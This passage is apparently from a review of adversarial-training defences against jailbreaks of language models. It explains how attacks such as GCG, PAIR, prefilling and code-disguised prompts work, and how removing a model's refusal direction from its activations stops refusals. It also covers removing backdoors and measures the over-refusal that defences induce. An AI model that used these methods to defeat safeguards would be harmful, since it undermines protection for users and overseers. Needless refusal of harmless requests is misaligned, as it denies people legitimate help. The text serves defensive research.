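| MT-Bench (scaled to 100) | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
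| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Unlike this table, the experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat can separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. On that model, R2D2 cut the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 6.5%, prefilling from 27.7% to 7.3%, GCG from 16.8% to 0.7%, AutoPrompt from 8.2% to zero and the many-shot attack from 20.8% to 2.6%. Direct requests never worked on the original model or the R2D2 version. Training with embedding attacks alone did better than R2D2 against PAIR (3.0%), prefilling (4.3%) and many-shot prompts (zero), and slightly worse against the rest. Adding latent attacks gave the lowest average success rate of all. The resulting model answered 96.2% of harmless requests, against 93.8% for R2D2, and scored 58.6 on MT-Bench, against 56.9 for R2D2 and 62.2 for the model trained with embedding attacks alone.

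R2D2 used more than 700 times as many forward and backward passes as the combined method and about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hours ratio is more useful for estimating hardware costs.

The choice of judge changes some of these comparisons. Under HarmBench's judge, PAIR succeeded 18.0% of the time against R2D2 and 17.7% against the model trained on embedding attacks, so the gap between them almost disappears. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that even StrongREJECT overcounts successes, and that in some cases most of the answers it marks as harmful are false positives. They also jailbroke their own Llama-3 model with a handwritten prompt that presented a request as a question about history.

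In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether latent attacks can remove a weakness when nobody has found the prompt that triggers it. They took five models with backdoors, meaning that other researchers had trained them to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a hidden string, and tried to remove the backdoors without using the strings. With the string present, one model's answers scored −12.9 on a reward model that gives safe answers higher scores. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −8.7, and adding latent attacks raised it to +2.7. Latent attacks also made training far more effective against the other four backdoors. The trainers had to know roughly what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but they didn't need the input that caused it.

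Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the jailbreak results. *MixAT* reports that at least one of several attacks broke the released Llama-3 model on 40% of requests, but a version retrained with the public code failed on 67.5%. On Zephyr, a setting that made the model more robust also reduced its score on an easy science test from 81% to 32%.

### Removing the signal for refusal

The methods so far use gradients to find a harmful direction inside the network. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, skip this search because they think they already know the direction. At each layer, they average the last-token activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the same average for harmless prompts. The difference is the refusal feature. Earlier work had found that removing this direction from the activations makes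 models stop refusing.

Suppose the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful prompt produces the activation (5, 5). The activation's component along this direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the refusal direction. The rest of the network then processes the request without the component that most clearly marked it as harmful.

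Training on internal values might also stop real prompts because very different attacks seem to depend on the same internal change, which a trainer can make without having the prompts. Yu and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks on three models and measured how successful attacks moved the activations. All four moved them roughly opposite to the refusal feature, far more consistently than chance would predict. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its normal value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

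They also claim that removing the feature is close to the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence is weaker. They compared it with 99 random directions per prompt. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually has very little effect, so beating 99 of them doesn't show that a gradient search couldn't find something worse.

Their training loss is

−q·E[ log p(r | x, feature removed) ] − (1 − q)·E[ log p(r | x) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ]

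where q is the probability of removing the feature from a harmful request in training. Every four steps, they recompute the feature from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, since the activations change as the model learns. This needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, against 11 of each for continuous or latent training.

On Mistral-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 70% to 22% and GCG's from 64% to 17%. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's fell from 30% to 12% and GCG's from 27% to 13%. GCG succeeded less often (9%) against the latent training model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, but PAIR succeeded more often (21%). The Llama model answered as many XSTest requests as before, although its training data included 150 XSTest examples.

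Only Yu and colleagues' method gave much protection against an attacker who has the weights and removes the refusal feature directly. This attack succeeded 53% of the time against the original Llama-3, 45% against the latent training model, and 10% against Yu and colleagues' model. A LessWrong post, *Latent adversarial training (LAT) improves the representation*, reports that latent training concentrates refusal in fewer directions, so a direction computed from the trained model makes a more effective attack. This may be one reason latent training lowered the success rate so little.

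The GCG attacks that still succeeded against the Llama model often made it switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the feature from requests in ordinary English, and they suspect that it misses signs of harm in other kinds of text.

### Mixing real prompts with perturbed embeddings

*MixAT* combines real prompts with continuous attacks. A model first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The attacker then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten prompt, so the training set of attacks is

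{ e(x′) + δ : x′ is a rewrite of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

If prompts were points on a line, with the plain request at 0, a rewrite at 10 and ε equal to 1, continuous training would cover −1 to 1. Training on the rewrite would cover only the point 10, and MixAT would cover 9 to 11. By default, MixAT uses rewrites in half of the training batches and perturbs the plain request in the other half, with the same losses as continuous training.

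The evaluation tried each harmful request directly and with six attacks, and counted it as broken if any attempt worked. This is stricter than averaging success rates across attacks. If one attack breaks 30% of requests and another breaks a different 30%, the average is 30%, but an attacker who tries both will break 60%. In the table, the first number is the percentage of the 40 harmful requests broken, and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest requests answered.

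| Model | Original | Continuous training | Rewrites only | MixAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 100 / 98.8 | 67.5 / 50.0 | 77.5 / 94.0 | 15.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0 / 98.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 70.0 / 84.4 | 25.0 / 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 / 99.2 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 85.0 / 71.6 | 15.0 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 / 98.8 | 82.5 / 42.0 | 100 / 92.0 | 7.5 / 47.2 |

Continuous training alone left the models open to rewriting attacks such as PAIR, and training on rewrites alone left them open to GCG, which succeeded on 55% of requests to Zephyr. Combining the two by perturbing the rewrites stopped most attacks of both kinds. Alternating between them without perturbing the rewrites was less effective, with attacks succeeding on 22.5% of requests to Zephyr and 37.5% to Llama-3. Computing all the training attacks in advance against the original Llama-3, rather than updating them as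 the model changed, raised the success rate of attacks on the trained model from 25% to 52.5%.

The gain in robustness came with heavy over-refusal. Three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the XSTest requests, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing more often in general. GCG also still succeeded 22.5% of the time on Llama-3. Adding some GCG prompts to the training cut this to 2.5%, but raised the training cost from about $8 to $64. At least for this attack, searching for real prompts still added robustness that the perturbations and rewrites had not provided.

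### An attacker without a target

Continuous and targeted latent training are both limited because, for each request, the attacker pushes the model towards one prewritten harmful answer, usually a direct one. Real jailbreaks also get models to answer as a fictional character, in code or in another language. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that refusal-feature training has a similar problem, because removing a single direction mostly produces direct compliance. Its method searches for many different perturbations at once, without a target answer.

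The attacker starts with 64 random directions. It adds each one in turn to the layer 10 activations at every token and records the average change in the layer 20 activations across eight harmful requests. These 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix C. The attacker then adjusts the directions over ten gradient steps to maximise the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values.

This rewards changes that are large and different from one another. For example, if two directions both produce the change (3, 0), the singular values are about 4.2 and 0, and the nuclear norm is about 4.2. If one produces (3, 0) and the other (0, 3), the singular values are 3 and 3, and the norm is 6. Averaging over several requests also favours directions that have the same effect on all the requests, which makes each direction a kind of universal perturbation.

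This objective can elicit harmful outputs without measuring harm, because the model normally refuses these requests and a large change in its later activations often means that it stops refusing. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine steps. Some directions produced role-play, some code and some other languages, although nobody had specified these styles.

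The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all of the directions, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would. Chen and colleagues tested the result with seven attacks, including one that disguises requests as code. They report average StrongREJECT scores, which are not success rates because they also reflect how useful a harmful answer is. The table gives the mean over the seven attacks, then the score for the code attack alone. Lower scores are better.

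| Model | Original | Targeted latent | Refusal-feature | Target-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 23.3 | 10.2 / 19.9 | 8.9 / 18.9 | 4.1 / 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 / 22.3 | 6.6 / 19.2 | 7.2 / 18.7 | 4.2 / 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 / 25.9 | 12.7 / 22.8 | 12.1 / 22.3 | 5.3 / 8.9 |

The code attack is the best evidence that the older methods are too narrow. They greatly reduced most of the other scores but barely changed the code attack's score, which the target-free method cut by more than 60% on every model. Distributional adversarial training, which varies the prompts but keeps a fixed harmful target, also left the code attack's score at around 20.

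An ablation on Qwen supports the same explanation. Training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked clearly better than training on one targeted direction. Fine-tuning without any perturbation reached the lowest training loss but gave the least robust model.

Over-refusal still increased on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound risky. The Llama model refused 19.5% of them, compared with 10.0% originally and 38.4% after targeted latent training. Chen and colleagues had trained on 1,000 other requests from the same benchmark, so the increase may be larger on unfamiliar requests.

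All seven attacks date from 2024 or earlier, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also note that their perturbations are straight-line steps away from a model's normal activations. Real jailbreaks may change the activations in more complicated ways, which no fixed set of added directions can fully cover.

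## What does regularisation contribute?

In adversarial training, the attacks determine which inputs a model is trained to refuse, and regularisation terms in the loss limit what else changes. Developers use these terms, and some related training objectives, to keep the model useful while it learns to refuse and to make its refusals generalise to more prompts.

### Keeping the model useful

The utility loss, also called a retain loss, is −log p(y | x) on ordinary prompts. Without it, a model could satisfy the toward and away losses by refusing everything. The utility loss penalises refusals of ordinary prompts. If the probability of a good answer falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 4.6.

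The retain loss is lowest when the model reproduces the dataset's answers with certainty, so it also pulls the model towards whatever style and quality those answers have. A KL penalty avoids this by comparing the model with its own state before adversarial training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p₀ for the original model and p for the new one, it is

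KL = Σ p₀(y | x) · log[ p₀(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. The trainer averages it over the retain set.

Suppose the original model answers a harmless prompt with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. The penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the probability of answering fell to 0.01, the penalty would be 3.8. The penalty is therefore small for small shifts, and about ten times as large for a collapse into refusal as for an even split.

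In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) replaced the retain loss with this penalty because their early experiments suggested a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a method with no retain set at all. It compares the trained model's odds of a refusal over a harmful answer, under attack, with the original model's odds without an attack. If h is the logarithm of the ratio of these odds, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when the trained model's odds are e² ≈ 7.4 times the original ones, and it rises if training pushes them further. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this keeps the model close enough to the original to prevent a collapse.

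### Over-refusal after training

A model can avoid collapse and still over-refuse. Hu and colleagues applied continuous adversarial training with the KL penalty to Llama-3-8B. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.7%, but the share of XSTest requests it answered fell from 66% to 46%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the MMLU score fell by 0.2 percentage points and the XSTest figure by 20. This is probably because the retain set consists of ordinary conversations and contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the penalty does little to stop the model from changing its behaviour on those requests.

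(The XSTest figures aren't comparable between studies. *MixAT* had the original Llama-3-8B answering 98%.)

Early evaluations missed some of this damage. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that testers used the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. R2D2's over-refusal became obvious only when harmless requests were also put in the template.

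In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on Llama-3-8B, using 130 harmless requests from OR-Bench that sound alarming. The original model refused 10% of them. The refusal rate was 19% after ordinary refusal training, 29% after refusal-feature training, 37% after untargeted latent training and 45% after targeted latent training. MMLU scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, so checking MMLU alone would not have revealed the extra refusals.

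Yi and colleagues also found that before adversarial training, the activations for alarming but harmless requests clustered with those for ordinary requests. After training, they lay between the harmless and harmful clusters.

Their remedy, which they call calibration, moves the activations back while the model is running. It isn't regularisation in the strict sense, since it changes no weights. For each layer, they fit a linear classifier, with weights w and bias b, that separates alarming but harmless requests from ordinary ones. If the classifier gives an activation h a probability above a low threshold P₀, they add

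[ (logit(P₀) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖ ] · w/‖w‖

where logit(P) = log(P/(1 − P)). This is the shortest shift that brings the probability down to P₀. They combined it with their own version of refusal-feature training, which removes only the parts of the refusal feature that vary least between requests. The table gives percentages, and the attack is a random search over prompt templates.

| Model | Over-refusal, original | Trained | Trained and calibrated | Attack success before and after calibration |
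| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 | 67.9 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 | 10.7 → 26.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 0 → 0 |

Calibration removed a good part of the over-refusal, but every model still refused at least twice as often as the original. (Yi and colleagues also give 26.2% for the calibrated Llama model elsewhere in the paper, without explaining the difference.)

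I expect some loss of robustness because the shift, like the attack used in training, removes a signal that makes a request look harmful.

The classifier also never learns to distinguish requests that only sound alarming from harmful ones, so a harmful request could trigger the shift too. The result on Mistral is consistent with this. On Llama-3, calibration made the attack much less successful, and Yi and colleagues don't explain why.

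### Evening out the embedding matrix

The remaining methods aim to make refusals hold more widely. Fu and Wang derived one from their theory of continuous training, in which the error bound is smaller when the embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. Their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty to the loss of continuous training:

β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ̄ is their mean. Singular values of 1 and 5 give a sum of 8, while 3 and 3 give zero. Unlike the KL penalty, this term doesn't depend on any prompt.

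They tested it on six models with six attacks. Four search for a suffix, and two reword or reframe the request. The table shows, in per cent, the mean success rate over the six attacks and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success, continuous training | With penalty | Win rate, continuous training | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
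| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.4 | 5.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 2.5 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 | 9.0 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.1 | 6.3 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty improves the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Their conclusion is fair for four models. Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful and slightly less robust, while Llama-2 and Qwen became more robust and slightly less useful. Llama-3.1 and Gemma did worse on both measures, though the differences on Gemma are small.

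It's also unclear how much the penalty contributed to these results. When Fu and Wang added it, they also cut the weight on the adversarial losses from 0.5 to 0.1. That change alone could make a model more useful and a little easier to attack, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. They don't report a run with the lower weight but without the penalty. Raising β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. They suspect that the optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the change in β, but a penalty that did very little would produce the same result.

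### Refusals that last beyond the first few tokens

Ordinary refusal training allows a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer h is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the answer's first token. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If the factors are 0.001 and 0.9, the model gives the harmful answer less than once in 1,000 tries, but an attacker who can force the first token succeeds nine times in ten.

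Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found evidence that chat models rely on this shortcut. They made the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests fell from 69% to 2% on Llama and from 85% to 1% on Gemma. They also compared the token probabilities that the chat and base versions assigned to harmful answers, and found that these differed mostly at the first few tokens. Supplying five tokens of a harmful answer jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 42% of requests.

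The shortcut helps explain why GCG works, since GCG targets only the opening of a harmful answer. It may also explain why sampling many answers at unusual settings works, because one will eventually start without a refusal.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained the model to recover from a bad start. Each recovery example consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The loss is

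0.2 · E[ −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + 0.8 · E[ −log p(y | x) ]

with k set to zero half the time and drawn from 1 to 100 otherwise. The second term is a retain loss on answers that the original model itself had written. Only 256 harmful requests were enough for a large effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With five tokens supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 3%, and with 40 tokens from 57% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

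Attacks that supply the start of an answer are almost identical to the training examples, so other kinds of attack are a better test. The success rate of varying the sampling settings fell from 55% to 11% on the same requests. GCG's fell from 37% to 18%, and from 66% to 19% on another set of requests. Deeper refusal clearly helped against GCG, but the attack still worked on nearly one request in five.

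Later research supports the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on preferences in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as large as after standard preference training, and the models were better at resisting attacks that supply the start of an unsafe answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still represent the harmfulness of an answer long after they start writing it. Inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn makes this signal easy to read from the activations, and the signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer. The problem therefore seems to be more that the models haven't learned to stop than that they lack this information.

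Qi and colleagues also designed a constraint for a different threat, in which an attacker removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Six training steps on harmful examples had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%, and the largest changes were again at the first tokens. Their constrained loss is

−Σ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log[ p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ) ] )

where yₜ is the answer's token at position t, both probabilities are conditional on the text before it, and σ is now the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to multiply each token's usual gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Suppose a token becomes ten times as probable as it was. With βₜ at 2, the weight falls to 0.02, so learning at that position nearly stops. With βₜ at 0.1 it is still 0.89. Qi and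 colleagues used 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the rest.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, a model gave harmful answers 89% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. Models trained with the constrained loss learned harmless tasks about as well, except that Llama's accuracy on maths problems reached 37% instead of 42%. The constraint is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers, but an attacker who has the weights can leave it out. The experiment didn't test whether it helps against jailbreak prompts.

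### Training on masked prompts, with a certificate

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted a mathematical guarantee. Their system makes many copies of a user's query, hides a random part of each copy from the model, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. It always leaves the system prompt and the chat template visible. Models normally do badly on partly hidden queries, so Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune the model to minimise −log p(y | x̃), where x̃ is a randomly masked prompt and y is the correct label or refusal. The masking works as regularisation because the model can't rely on any single token.

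Suppose the query has N tokens, each copy keeps k of them, and an attacker changes r. The share of copies that contain none of the changed tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. These copies vote exactly as before. In the worst case, all the others switch from refusing to complying, so the refusing side loses 1 − ρ of the vote and the complying side gains the same amount. The majority is certain to hold only if refusal was ahead by more than 2(1 − ρ).

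If each copy keeps 8 of 20 tokens, one changed token gives ρ = 0.6. Refusal then needs a lead of more than 0.8, or over 90% of the vote, which is achievable. But Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens. One changed token then appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to control the vote. This gives ρ = 0.3 and a required lead of 1.4, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1.

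The paper's theorem gives the required lead as 1 − 2ρ, but its proof arrives at 2(1 − ρ). The paper reports that the typical query at this setting has a certificate against eight changed tokens, but the proof doesn't support a certificate against even one. Keeping 40% of the tokens would allow a certificate against one changed token, but would lower the MMLU score from 67.9% to 62.4%.

A valid certificate would still leave out most jailbreaks. The proof compares two queries of the same length, so it covers swapped tokens but not an appended suffix. It also doesn't cover translating a request or putting it inside a story, because these change nearly every token. The certificate guarantees only that the vote stays the same, which doesn't help if the model would have answered the original request.

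In ordinary tests on Llama-3-8B, the system cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the rates of two other automated attacks from around 70% to below 2%. Those tests compare the whole system with an undefended model, so they don't show how much the noise training added to the effect of the voting.

### Asking for the same behaviour with and without an attack

Many jailbreaks wrap a request in extra text, such as a role-play, that has nothing to do with whether the model should answer. In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave as if the extra text weren't there.

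Output consistency training samples an answer y from the original model on the clean request, then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the wrapped one:

−log p(y | wrapped request), with y drawn from p₀( · | clean request)

Nobody has to write refusals, and the targets never go out of date, because the current model produces them. Activation consistency training instead matches the internal values. Its loss is the average of

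‖ h(wrapped request) − h₀(clean request) ‖²

over all layers, where h and h₀ are the activations of the new and original models. It covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, since matching at every position made training unstable.

Irpan and colleagues put HarmBench requests in several kinds of wrapper and trained on the 830 to 1,330 cases in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. They tested the resulting models on other harmful requests, using both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on refusals from an older model, and ran preference training that favours the response to the clean request over the response to the wrapped one. In the table, the first number is the attack success rate on the ClearHarm set, and the second is the share of 105 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model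 answered.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.8 / 98.1 | 76.4 / 97.1 | 67.8 / 98.1 |
| Output consistency | 33.7 / 92.4 | 11.0 / 89.4 | 2.9 / 73.1 |
| Activation consistency | 72.4 / 100 | 56.3 / 100 | 52.2 / 95.2 |
| Refusals from an older model | 3.9 / 81.9 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 11.2 / 87.5 |
| Preference training | 20.8 / 91.4 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 3.5 / 63.8 |

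Output consistency was far more effective than activation consistency, but it also caused more over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues had expected activation consistency to be either unworkable or much better. They chose each model by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help, but didn't try it.

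Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already has. If a model answers the clean request harmfully, the method trains it to answer harmfully under every wrapper too, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their data. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later work by Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

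### Penalties or attack examples?

Irpan and colleagues' comparison comes closest to separating the effect of the training objective from that of the attack examples, because all four methods trained on wrapped versions of HarmBench requests. Plain fine-tuning on an older model's refusals, with no consistency objective, removed most of the vulnerability on all three models. It did better than output consistency on both Gemma models but worse on Gemini. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on wrapped requests paired with refusals, regardless of which model generated the refusals.

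The objective still matters, since activation consistency used the same kind of examples and left more than half of the ClearHarm attacks working. The effect on over-refusal was inconsistent. Output consistency preserved more helpfulness than training on the older model's refusals on Gemma 3 27B, but less on Gemini. These figures come from only 105 harmless prompts, so each could be off by several points. The clearest benefit of using fresh answers was a small gain in MMLU score, 0.5 to 1.6 points over training on the older model's refusals.

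Hu and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on the same generated prompts, one with embedding attacks and one without. At least one of five attacks succeeded for 88% of requests to the version trained without embedding attacks, compared with 36% for the version trained with them. They also plotted robustness against helpfulness, but varied the weight of the KL penalty together with the number of attack steps, so the penalty's separate effect can't be determined from the plot.

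The early-token constraint is the one case in which adding a penalty made a large difference while the training data stayed the same, and it was tested against fine-tuning attacks. For jailbreak prompts, none of these studies compared all four versions of the same model: trained with the attack examples alone, with the penalty alone, with both, and with neither.

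## Can a model learn to resist without being shown attacks?

Adversarial training needs attacks, either real prompts or internal perturbations that stand in for them. But the many jailbreaks for one request are all meant to produce much the same harmful answer. A developer can therefore target the answer, the model's judgement about whether to give it, or the knowledge it would need, instead of the prompts.

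### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the internal states behind a harmful answer don't depend on the prompt that led to it. The method trains the model so that those states no longer produce a coherent answer. The developer needs examples of harmful answers, but not of attacks.

The training data consists of a circuit breaker set of harmful text and a retain set of ordinary conversations, XSTest requests and, for Llama-3, some extra refusals. Because Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, a request in the training text could activate its refusal instead of the states that the method targets. Zou and colleagues found that deleting the requests and keeping only the harmful answers works.

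Let h₀ be the original model's activations on a piece of text, and h those of the model in training. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

max( 0, h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h₀ is (3, 4) and h is (4, 3), the loss is 24/25 = 0.96. If h moves to (4, −3), the loss is zero, and training has no reason to push it further. On the retain set, the loss is the distance ‖h − h₀‖, which keeps the activations where they were. At step t of T, the total is

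α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

where α is a constant. Training therefore starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weights on the two losses.

The researchers applied this at layers 10 and 20. When they gave the trained Llama-3 model the opening of a harmful answer, its activations diverged from the original model's before it generated any tokens.

The researchers tested the models on HarmBench requests. They used none of the attacks in training, although they chose some settings by checking them against a stored set of attack prompts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with R2D2 for comparison.

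| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Mean of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

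R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and much worse against most of the others. Circuit breakers lowered MT-Bench scores by less than 0.1 points out of 10. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

The method still depends on the developer anticipating kinds of harm, though no longer kinds of attack. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm and tested them on others, the protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. For example, a model trained only on cybercrime generalised less well than one trained on illegal activities more broadly.

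*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) soon improved the embedding attack and raised its success rate to 100% on both models. The original paper had already called this attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it matters mainly for open models. Their attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. The original results for this attack were therefore far too optimistic, but the new result is little evidence about prompts that a customer could type.

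The benchmark by Xu and colleagues measured how much circuit breakers reduced the success rate of each of 13 prompt attacks, relative to the undefended model. The average reduction was 71% on Mistral and 77% on Llama-3, compared with 87% and 90% in the original circuit breakers paper, which used different attacks. The reduction varied a lot between attacks. On Llama-3, it was only 29% for an attack that disguises requests as code, which still succeeded about 41% of the time, and only 24% for a multi-turn attack. The multi-turn result isn't surprising, because the original paper had focused on single-turn conversations.

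An attacker who can only send prompts must make the model produce harmful content through internal states that rerouting didn't cover. Code and gradually built conversations seem to be two ways to do this. Doing so is harder than getting past a refusal at the start of an answer, because the circuit breakers can still act partway through.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training these models to recall the company's safety policies and apply them in the chain of thought. Earlier methods used written policies only to label or compare answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

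The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model prompts from various safety categories, together with the text of the relevant policy, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results and filters out bad ones.
3. Delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The model now has to produce reasoning that cites the policy without seeing it, so it learns the content of the policy as well as how to use it.
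4. Continue with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The scoring model from the second step supplies the reward, based on the policies.

Nobody has to write the sample answers by hand. In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request for help evading the police and tells the model, o1, not to print the decoded text. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to trick it, checks the policy and refuses. A model that had only learned to recognise harmful wording could easily miss such a request.

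OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT and at answering the harmless requests in XSTest. Most of the methods covered so far made models better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at answering harmless requests. One plausible reason o1 improved at both is that a policy also describes what is allowed, so the model can recognise through reasoning that a request only sounds dangerous and answer it.

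These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the four models differ in many other ways. The same problem affects the results of Xu and colleagues. Of ten models, o1-mini had the lowest average attack success rate, at 16.8%, but its developers had also filtered its training data and added other guardrails. Having a reasoning mode isn't enough, since Qwen3-235B has one and averaged 61.8%. Even against o1-mini, an attack that hides a request inside another task succeeded 68.5% of the time, and a multi-turn attack succeeded 53% of the time.

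*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models back to the base model, and uses this to make those models safer at inference time.

### More time to think

If reasoning about the policy is what protects a model, more reasoning should protect it better. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They changed only how much reasoning they asked for, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between different models.

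Many of the tests used arithmetic, where success is unambiguous. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, for instance, or seven times the right number. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning just to follow the attacker's instructions.

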